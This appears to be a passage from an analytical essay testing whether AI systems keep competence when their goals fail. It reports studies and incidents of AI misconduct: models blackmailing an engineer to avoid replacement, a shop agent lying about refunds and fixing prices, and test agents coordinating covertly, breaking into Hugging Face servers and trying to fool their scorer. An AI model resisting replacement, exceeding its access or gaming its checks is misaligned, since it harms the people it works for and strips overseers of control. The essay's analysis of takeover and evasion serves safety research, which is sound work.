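Shah and colleagues also tested one agent under two changes. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional landscape in the correct order, usually by following a partner that knew the order. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they gave it a partner that always took a wrong order, it moved around the obstacles capably and followed the partner from one penalty to the next, although it could observe the penalties. The inverted view caused a failure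 of competence, while the wrong partner caused a dangerous failure that also hurt the agent's score more. Doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1, but following the wrong partner earned a large negative total.

So novelty alone did not determine the outcome. An upside-down view disrupts what the agent needs to navigate, while a misleading partner disrupts only what it had been using to choose its destination. The earlier thought experiment, about a server agent that kept to its permissions only under review, described this kind of difference, and the sphere experiment shows it in a trained system.

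In two of Shah and colleagues' other games, the agent's own success created the new situation. One agent collected apples for points and shields to protect itself from monsters. It had trained on rounds of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In rounds of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting useless shields and neglected the apples. An agent trained on rounds of 100 steps did not make this mistake. In the other game, an agent learned to chop trees, which regrow more slowly when few are left. Once it was good at chopping, it cleared the forest, and it learned restraint only after a long period with almost no reward. When the researchers removed the minimum rate of regrowth, the trees died out for good before the agent learned restraint.

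The effect can appear without any retraining. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten example conversations in which the computer asks for two unknown values before working out a sum. Gopher could also handle sums with one or three unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it first asked what 6 was, then gave the correct answer. It could do the arithmetic, but it had picked up the aim of asking at least one question.

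Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralisation, so the examples don't show how often it happens. The changes were also small. After the coin moved, the CoinRun agents faced the same controls, monsters and kinds of obstacle, and needed only skills they had practised. These experiments refute the strong version of the symmetry objection, because trained systems sometimes keep their competence when their goals fail to generalise. They provide little evidence about whether competence carries over to a new kind of problem, where the objection is more plausible.

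### When a narrow lesson spreads

Language models have far broader skills than game-playing agents, and in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training on a narrow task could change a model's behaviour broadly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small, specialised set of examples in which users asked for help with programming and the answers contained code with security holes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

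Insecure code was not enough by itself to cause this effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that Betley and colleagues did not see it after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. The affected models also misbehaved only some of the time. When *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeated the training on an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, 6.6% of the model's coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.7% in the original work.

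Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in fields including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, then tested it with 44 questions on other subjects. Every set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while correct answers in the same fields did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money fast. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

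The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving inaccurate responses. A reward is a number and contains no malicious behaviour to copy, so they suggest the training drew on something the model already had. Inside GPT-4o they found a pattern of activity, which they call a toxic persona, that grew stronger after the bad training. When they strengthened it in the original model, the model misbehaved, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, those models behaved better. This fits the idea of a goal as a pointer to knowledge already in the network. The pointer is also easy to move back, since about 200 harmless examples were enough to undo the effect of the insecure code.

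A little training changes what a model pursues, and the model can still write fluent, well-informed answers. This seems to count against the skeptics, but the usual scoring method leaves out evidence they need. Researchers typically discard incoherent answers and report how many of the rest are misaligned, which excludes cases where the model's competence failed. In the Qwen replication, misaligned answers made up 6.6% of the coherent answers but only 4.8% of all answers, so about 27% of the answers must have failed the coherence test.

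Wang and colleagues saw a related problem when they kept rewarding o3-mini for wrong answers. The model became more misaligned but also more incoherent, so they reported results from the latest version that was still below 5% incoherence. When they used flawed data written by people, they got broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. These results fit the moderate version of the objection, that whatever disrupts a model's goal tends to disrupt its competence too.

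Domingues and colleagues measured what models can do separately from what they pursue. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and tested them for eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, flattery and dangerous advice. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. If a model misbehaved at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterwards, its shift was (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*). A model that went from 20% to 60% would have a shift of 0.5, because it moved half the distance from 20% to 100%. They also tracked how many answers were coherent and how the models did on standard tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

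| Model | Shift towards misconduct | Change in test scores (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

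The answer depends on the measure of competence. Test scores barely changed for six of the eight models, including Llama, whose conduct worsened considerably, so by that measure Llama's result belongs in the dangerous cell. But coherence fell noticeably in every model whose conduct changed much. The eight models' rankings by misconduct and by lost coherence are fairly similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Domingues and colleagues still regard the loss of coherence as a side effect, because it does not track misconduct consistently. Qwen3-8B lost the most coherence, but its conduct worsened only moderately.

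Eight models are too few to settle this, and fine-tuning may have changed some of them more than others in every respect. It had almost no effect on Qwen3.8-27B, perhaps because the method was applied to only part of that model's unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once and used AI judges to grade the answers. Some misconduct may be a loss of skill, since a model that invents facts may no longer know the right ones.

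Emergent misalignment also differs from the failure in CoinRun. The CoinRun agents went wrong because their situation changed, whereas the models with emergent misalignment went wrong after further training, on ordinary questions they had previously handled well. The experiments therefore show that training can shift a model's conduct far more than its knowledge, but not that an unfamiliar situation would do the same.

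### Good conduct that travelled and good conduct that faded

If bad conduct can spread from one subject to many, good conduct might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They trained two models identically for 95% of the compute. For the remaining 5%, one model continued with standard training, and the other was rewarded, in conversations about health, for traits such as truthfulness, caution about risk and openness to correction.

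The researchers then compared the two models on 19 tests unrelated to health. The health-trained model did better on 17 of them, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points higher. Fourteen of the improvements and one of the declines were statistically significant. On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. These effects are large for a small amount of training on another subject, though a model that scores 0.400 still cheats often.

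A second model, trained on a wider range of subjects, beat its counterpart on 44 of 53 tests. None of the skill measures that Jagadeesh and colleagues report for this model declined. Its score rose from 0.715 to 0.762 on a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 0.234 to 0.305 on a test of practical software engineering. The result belongs in the upper left cell, where the goal and competence both hold.

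Some of the improvement came from more frequent refusals. The more broadly trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for its counterpart, and refusals in everyday conversation rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused. It also did better on 14 of 16 tests built from real user data, so it is less likely to have merely learned to recognise artificial tests.

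The trained conduct was also harder to change. On five health and mental-health tests, an instruction to act as a bad medical adviser cut the standard model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, but cut the more broadly trained model's score only from 0.455 to about 0.336. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, the kind of training that causes emergent misalignment. A general measure of good conduct fell by 0.36 in a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning and by 0.08 in one that had received the beneficial training. That comparison does not show that the beneficial content of the training made the difference, since any long course of reinforcement learning might make a model's habits harder to change.

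This is the best evidence here against the premise that trained goals will fail in unfamiliar situations. The main doubt, which Jagadeesh and colleagues raise themselves, is that honesty about a medical study and honesty about a computer program may depend on the same underlying tendency, so the tests may be less foreign than they look. They regard this shared tendency as part of their hypothesis. Developers would want a model to have a general tendency to be honest when it has an opportunity to seize power, but these tests mostly change the subject and the format. They do not offer the model control that its overseers could not take back.

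Another OpenAI experiment, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), had a much less encouraging result. The researchers tried to improve a model's behaviour during midtraining, a stage between its first training on internet text and its later training with rewards. They trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, about AI systems that face a temptation and behave well. They trained a second copy on documents in which the AI behaves badly, and a third copy skipped midtraining. All three then had the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

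On multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the documents, the copy trained on documents about good conduct ranked first and the one trained on documents about bad conduct ranked last, as expected. In more realistic conversations, these two copies behaved similarly on all but two of the tests, and on one of those two the copy trained on bad conduct behaved better. When the models acted as agents, in tests of covert rule-breaking and cheating at impossible programming tasks, all three behaved about equally well on average. The documents therefore made no consistent difference to conduct once the tests no longer resembled them. All three models also kept similar general ability.

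The two studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but one of Jagadeesh and colleagues' controls offers a clue. They trained another model on the multi-subject conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness, and its conduct did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked. So the reward for good behaviour mattered, and exposure to the subject matter was not enough. The stories' effect also had to survive a long course of later training, whereas Jagadeesh and colleagues gave their rewards during the final stage they tested.

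### A planted chance to blackmail

Most of these tests give a model little to gain from misbehaving, but in 2025 the AI company Anthropic built simulations that offered a strong motive and an opportunity to misbehave. The programmer Simon Willison describes one from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4. The model had access to emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail the engineer.

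Anthropic then tested 16 models and found the problem in other companies' models as well as its own. According to the news site VentureBeat, leading models resorted to blackmail in 65% to 96% of tests when the scenario combined a conflict over goals with a threat to the model. Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers, called this agentic misalignment, meaning that a model independently chooses harmful actions to achieve its goals. Nobody is known to have trained these models on blackmail, so the opportunities were new to them at least in that respect.

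These results fall in the dangerous cell, but on a small scale. The models' restraint failed, and they were still competent enough to notice a secret, see how to use it and write a threat. Those skills are close to ordinary office work, and the fiction that models learn from contains many blackmail plots. The rates also measure only attempts, not whether a real engineer would have given in, reported the message or switched the system off. Skeptics expect an unpractised AI to misjudge those reactions.

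The scenarios are contrived. The experimenters supplied the secret, the deadline and a victim with the power to cancel the replacement, whereas in a real inbox such clues would be scattered among thousands of routine messages. A model might also treat the situation as fiction or a test and write what the plot seems to call for. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often models would resort to blackmail in real workplaces.

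The criticism weakens the evidence of competence more than the evidence of weak restraint. The experimenters laid out the opening so clearly that they removed much of the work of finding and assessing it, so the models' success at that stage proves little. But a firm restraint should hold even when the temptation is obvious and somewhat implausible. If a model blackmails people only when it thinks the situation is unreal, people are safe from blackmail only as long as it recognises real situations correctly.

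OpenAI's midtraining study used a lightly adapted version of the blackmail scenario. Both copies of the model trained on stories about AI behaved better than the copy that was not, and the one trained on stories about good conduct did best. Blackmail was the only conversation test on which conduct did not improve during reinforcement learning, even though the same training made the models better at mathematics and programming. These models had no safety training, so the result does not show how a finished product would behave.

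### Scoring goal and skill in the same trial

Trained systems have failed in their goals and in their competence, once within a single agent, and good conduct rewarded in training has carried over to very different subjects. But none of these experiments varies how unfamiliar a real opportunity to seize power is while scoring goals and competence separately. Domingues and colleagues come closest, because they measure misconduct, coherence and skill separately, but they vary the subject of a question, and their skill tests are unrelated to seizing power.

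An experiment to test the symmetry objection would need to present a model with a series of openings, from nearly familiar to very strange, and score separately whether it tried to exploit each one and whether the attempt would have worked. Researchers could also check competence on its own. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning or a suitable instruction is enough to make it do the task well. A version of the model without safety training could therefore be explicitly told to exploit each opening, and its success would show what the model could do if it tried.

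Suppose researchers ran 1,000 trials at each of three levels and got these invented results.

| How strange the opening is | Goal fails | Goal fails and competence holds | Share of goal failures that the model bungles (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly | 20 | 16 | 20% |
| Moderately | 100 | **50** | 50% |
| Very | 300 | 30 | 90% |

Here stranger openings do make the model clumsier, as the moderate version of the objection holds. But the danger rises from 1.6% to 5% before it falls to 3%, because a moderately strange opening weakens the model's restraint while leaving much of its skill intact. A skeptic who tested only very strange openings would miss the worst case, and so would a developer who tested only familiar ones. Real results might look quite different. If skill collapsed as soon as restraint did, the third column would be close to zero throughout.

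As with any staged opportunity, the hardest part would be convincing the model that the openings are real. But researchers can study competence without temptation by giving models legitimate tasks unlike any they have seen.

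## How well models handle tasks they were not trained for

If the symmetry objection is right, a model's competence should collapse on tasks that differ enough from its training. Researchers can test this with harmless tasks, but they have to specify how each one differs. A game with unknown rules and a research question without a known answer both take a model beyond what it has practised. Attacking an unfamiliar computer network, however, mostly requires skills that developers train heavily.

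### Games without instructions

The most deliberate test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released in March 2026. Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning. An easy first level gives some idea of how the game works, and later levels combine those lessons with new ones.

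To make the games new, the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied only on basic notions such as objects that persist and collide. They also checked whether one program could solve two of the games while being at most half as long as two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. Only 25 games are public, and the other 110 are private and deliberately unlike them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it for the set only if at least two of them finished it on their first attempt.

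The score measures efficiency. If a typical successful human tester needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. Later levels count for more. The testers stop a model that uses more than five times the human number of actions, so a model that finished every level just within that limit would score only about 4%.

The harness, the software that connects a model to a game, also affects the score. These results all come from private games run with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike.

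| Date in 2026 | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 62.7% |

In the spring, the results looked like strong support for the skeptics. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recordings of the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models usually noticed what a key did but did not work out what it was for. They often mistook a new game for an old one, such as Tetris or Frogger, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions with a mistaken idea of what clicking did, then kept that idea in the second level and never recovered. An AI attempting a takeover could make the same kind of mistake if it took a lucky first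 success as proof that it understood the people it was dealing with.

By September these failures had become much rarer. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra recorded each game's objects and rules in its own shorthand and used these notes to plan several moves ahead. In runs with a better memory, it needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

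### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize also tested Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, where it scored 99.9%. The Standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every move and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning and summarises the history when it grows too long. The earlier models' scores in the table come from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a gap that reflects a difference in memory as well as in model.

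Memory matters a great deal in these games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change that OpenAI had already made for GPT-5.6 Sol. The change raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without retraining. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and the public games are easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none".

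Some of what looked like poor reasoning in unfamiliar games was therefore forgetting. This weakens the skeptics' case, because forgetting is easy to fix and companies that deploy agents will usually fix it. The Standard harness is better for measuring progress between models, but the Provider Adapter is closer to the setup an agent would have if it had a real chance to seize power.

A harness can also contain strategies that people have written for the games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In such cases, people supply some of the skill, and a rogue AI could not count on that help.

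### Whether practice explains the rise

Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic has not explained the improvement. ARC Prize believes that developers trained models on material similar to its two earlier tests, whether or not they intended to. While solving one of those puzzles, a Google model used the tests' numbering of colours, which its instructions had not mentioned.

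Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzles. It scored 43.4, level with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games.

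Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one weak result could be a fluke. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggests. The companies do not publish their training data, so nobody outside them can check whether the models practised on similar games. Such practice could make the format familiar, but a model would still have to discover the rules of the private games.

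If practice accounts for most of the rise, that supports Reed's view that AI systems get good at what they can practise. It is little comfort, though, because the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months. Skeptics then have to base their argument on skills that developers cannot turn into practice games, such as handling suspicious investigators.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra matches human ability in general. Its games have fixed rules and a definite end, and a player who makes a mistake usually loses only a few moves. A real opportunity to seize power wouldn't start with an easy level, and other people could change the rules partway through.

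### A long attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can carry out a long plan in a field where developers train them heavily. It built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers, and asks a model to take control of it. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

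AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the first version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Complete attacks in 10 runs | Average steps completed, where given |
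|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | – |

The newer version also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before. Ten runs are too few for precise comparisons, since the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the three complete attacks show that small errors do not always add up to failure over 32 steps.

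If all 32 steps had been equally hard and independent, the first version's 30% chance of finishing would mean about 96% reliability at each step, and its runs would have averaged about 18 steps. They averaged 22, which suggests that it failed mostly at a few difficult steps later in the attack. This fits the skeptics' view that a plan is only as good as its weakest part, although the newer version evidently got past those steps more often.

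The models had not seen the network before, but attacking it took skills they already had. The exercise also left out much of what makes a real attack difficult. AISI gave the models a way into the network and told them to attack it. Nobody was defending it, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. In *When AI leaves the lab*, the UK government similarly warns that tests in artificial environments provide only limited evidence about real-world use.

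*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a later report by the security company Irregular, found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Astra scored 52% on evasion, or avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Evasion is the part of the test closest to the secrecy that a takeover would need, so the lack of progress there supports the skeptics' view.

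Kimi K3 tied with Opus 5 on Ning's puzzles, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the most recent leading models in cyber tests. It scored 32.2% on one of these tests, against 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models may not be the ones Ning tested. Still, being good at unfamiliar puzzles evidently does not make a model equally good at everything else.

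### Earning money and dealing with people

A patient AI might begin by building up money through ordinary business. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, tests a simple version of this task by having an agent run a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job, such as ordering stock or setting a price, is easy, but the agent has to keep the business running for a long time. The researchers note that the ability to acquire capital could also be used for harm.

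Performance often deteriorated over long runs. Some models made a good profit in most attempts, but every model had attempts that went wrong when it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. The models rarely recovered from these mistakes. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and the point at which a model's memory filled up, so better memory alone might not have prevented them.

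*AutoVend* (2026) introduces a larger test of the same kind and describes how researchers have extended the idea. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena version several agents compete with one another. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned a starting balance of $500 into about $8,000 on average. The model also promised customers refunds that it did not pay and, in the Arena, coordinated prices with its rivals. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, so its dishonesty was partly obedience. It was still competent at using dishonest methods for gain, and this combination of dishonesty and competence worries defenders.

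Real customers were harder to handle. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude tracked down unusual products for customers, but it also sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and told customers to send payments to an account it made up. The shop lost money. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit, but people could still persuade them to accept bad deals.

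The shop is in one respect a better test than the simulation, because its customers could invent new ways to take advantage of the model. But they were friendly and had little at stake, whereas accomplices in a takeover would have strong reasons to cheat the AI or report it. A model that gives away stock to anyone who tells it a convincing story would be bad at conspiring with such people. However, much of the improvement between the two phases came from ordinary business tools and procedures, which an agent already working for a company would have.

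Evidence from strategy games is more limited. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The game is a sequel to a very well-documented one, so the model's training data probably covered the general strategy. Its opponents also follow programmed rules, so the win is weak evidence of how well the model would bargain with or fight people.

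### Research without an answer key

Open-ended research is a better test of whether a model can choose a direction when nobody knows what will work. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI, so the agents could not have read the answers. Each agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and the papers' authors graded the results.

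The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote all the programs and ran all the experiments without human help. But they made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results. Another attempt at one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

This is some of the best evidence for the skeptics, because the agents had every technical skill the job required. They lacked something like Byrnes's discernment, the ability to spot a promising idea before testing it, and a takeover would require a lot of it. GPT-5.6 Sol does much better on tasks with an outside check. OpenAI says the model solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and other people can verify a proof line by line.

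However, two papers are a very small sample. The authors may also have preferred approaches like their own, and six days is a short time for anyone to do original research. A takeover also might not require original ideas, since an AI could copy a method from past coups and conquests.

### Erratic errors and consistent errors

Even when a model fails at a long task, it matters how it fails. Hägele and colleagues, in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), ask whether a model makes the same mistake each time or a different one. They use a standard formula from statistics:

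error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. On a multiple-choice question, a model that always picks the same wrong option has high bias, and one that picks a different option on each attempt has high variance. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0% when all the error is consistent and 100% when all of it comes from scatter.

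The researchers found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The effect of model size was mixed, but larger models were more erratic in several settings. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would support the moderate version of the symmetry objection, because a takeover is a very long task and a model that had lost its intended goal would be unlikely to pursue another one consistently.

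One weakness of this argument is that the measure is a share, so it can rise even when a model improves in every way.

| | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 90 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Larger model | 98 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |

By this measure the larger model is more incoherent (80%, compared with 50% for the smaller model), but its answers scatter much less and its total error is only a tenth as large. A reader who saw only the incoherence figures might expect the larger model to be worse at long plans.

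A more serious problem is that the measure compares separate attempts and ignores how well the model acts within each one. Suppose an agent behaves perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 and carries out a skilful theft in the other. If a run scores 1 when it contains a theft and 0 when it does not, with 0 as the right answer, the average is 0.01, so the bias² is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. Error-incoherence is therefore 99%, although the theft itself was coherent. In general, if a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, its error-incoherence on this scoring is 1 − *p*, so rare misconduct looks erratic however well the model executes it.

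The measure also cannot detect a model that hides its goal, because such a model would answer test questions correctly and its plans would add nothing to either term. The finding about long tasks is still useful evidence that models become less predictable the longer they work. It applies most directly to a takeover that needs one agent to follow one plan for months, and less to a short theft or to a group of agents that can check each other's work.

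### Which parts of a takeover the tests resemble

By autumn 2026, models performed well on unfamiliar tasks when they could try things and see at once whether they had worked, but much less well when success depended on judgement or on other people.

| Part of a takeover | Closest test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how an unfamiliar system behaves | ARC-AGI-3 | Rules that change, mistakes that are hard to undo |
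| Taking over computers | AISI's simulated network | Getting in, active defenders, penalties for raising alarms |
| Building up money | Vending-Bench | Real customers, banks and courts |
| Dealing with people | Project Vend | People with a strong reason to resist or report the AI |
| Choosing a plan without a known answer | Kirgis and colleagues' research tasks | Opponents, and more than six days to work |

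The first two rows favour the defenders and the last two favour the skeptics, with money somewhere in between. An AI that only had to exploit a technical lapse, like the server agent whose logs nobody was reviewing, could probably rely on the skills in the first two rows. An AI that wanted lasting control over a society would need to combine all five skills.

None of these tests covers keeping a secret for a long time, keeping accomplices loyal or holding power after seizing it. In each test, people also gave the model a task and expected it to try. A model with a real chance to seize power would first have to notice that chance while doing other work.

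## What AI agents did with unplanned openings

In the summer of 2026, AI agents working on other tasks noticed openings that nobody had planted. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each disclosed that agents under test had attacked computer systems or people outside the test. These agents did not try to gain lasting control over anyone, so the cases are not power opportunities in the full sense. But unlike the planted chances to blackmail an engineer, they involved real targets.

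### A break-in to study a check that did not exist

On 7 July, OpenAI began a large round of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It launched at least tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents instead left one another messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

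OpenAI let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

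The agents were trying to pass their test, and many had a task that seems to have been impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These are 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the task. They could have passed by submitting these answers. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer, the program that grades them, would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI was running no such check. The agents spent days trying to fool the one they expected, and broke into Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how it worked.

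Some earlier accounts, including Fortune (2026), said the agents were looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that motive too, but it was less often the main one. They used AI systems to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
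| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts are rough. The investigators had six days to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was one of the models that had taken part. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

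Two-thirds of the agents in the sample had a broad interest in infrastructure and login details, which would be useful for many purposes. Skeptics can fairly call the agents' aim narrow, but their behavior is a modest example of instrumental convergence, because the small goal of passing a test gave them a reason to gain control of other people's computers.

### What training had rewarded

The attack partly resembled behaviour that training had rewarded. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It later reviewed the training records and found that the model had increasingly probed off-limits parts of its surroundings, and that training had rewarded this when it succeeded. One agent, asked to recreate a program it was not supposed to see, got access to the original, copied it and earned a reward. Agents had also occasionally improvised ways to message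 one another, and training had reinforced that too.

This fits the first branch of the skeptics' dilemma, in which an opening resembles training and trained values apply. Here, training had rewarded the wrong conduct. This supports the defenders' view of feedback, since the same rewards that made the model better at solving problems also encouraged it to cheat. It is much weaker evidence about whether skill would survive in an unfamiliar situation, because the agents had practised both hacking and cheating.

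METR has asked whether investigators can trace such misbehaviour to particular training runs, according to The Decoder. In this case, OpenAI did the tracing itself. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

The agents' restraint also depended heavily on their setup. After the attack, OpenAI gave models the software and standing instructions from its coding product and tested how often they broke into out-of-bounds systems. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its previous level. If the models were equally skilled at hacking in both setups, removing the usual instructions weakened only their restraint. This resembles the earlier example of the server agent, which kept to its permissions only under review.

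### Hundreds of agents organising themselves

The episode's scale was its least familiar part. OpenAI trains its models to share work with a small number of helper agents through an official tool, but in this episode hundreds of agents with separate tasks organised themselves on an improvised message board. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. The agents developed rules for claiming a job, calling a halt and vetoing a plan. When the board became crowded, two of them independently invented personal mailboxes.

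Some agents ruined their chances of passing to run experiments that might help the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even with much more time. This counts against the idea that competence disappears outside familiar conditions.

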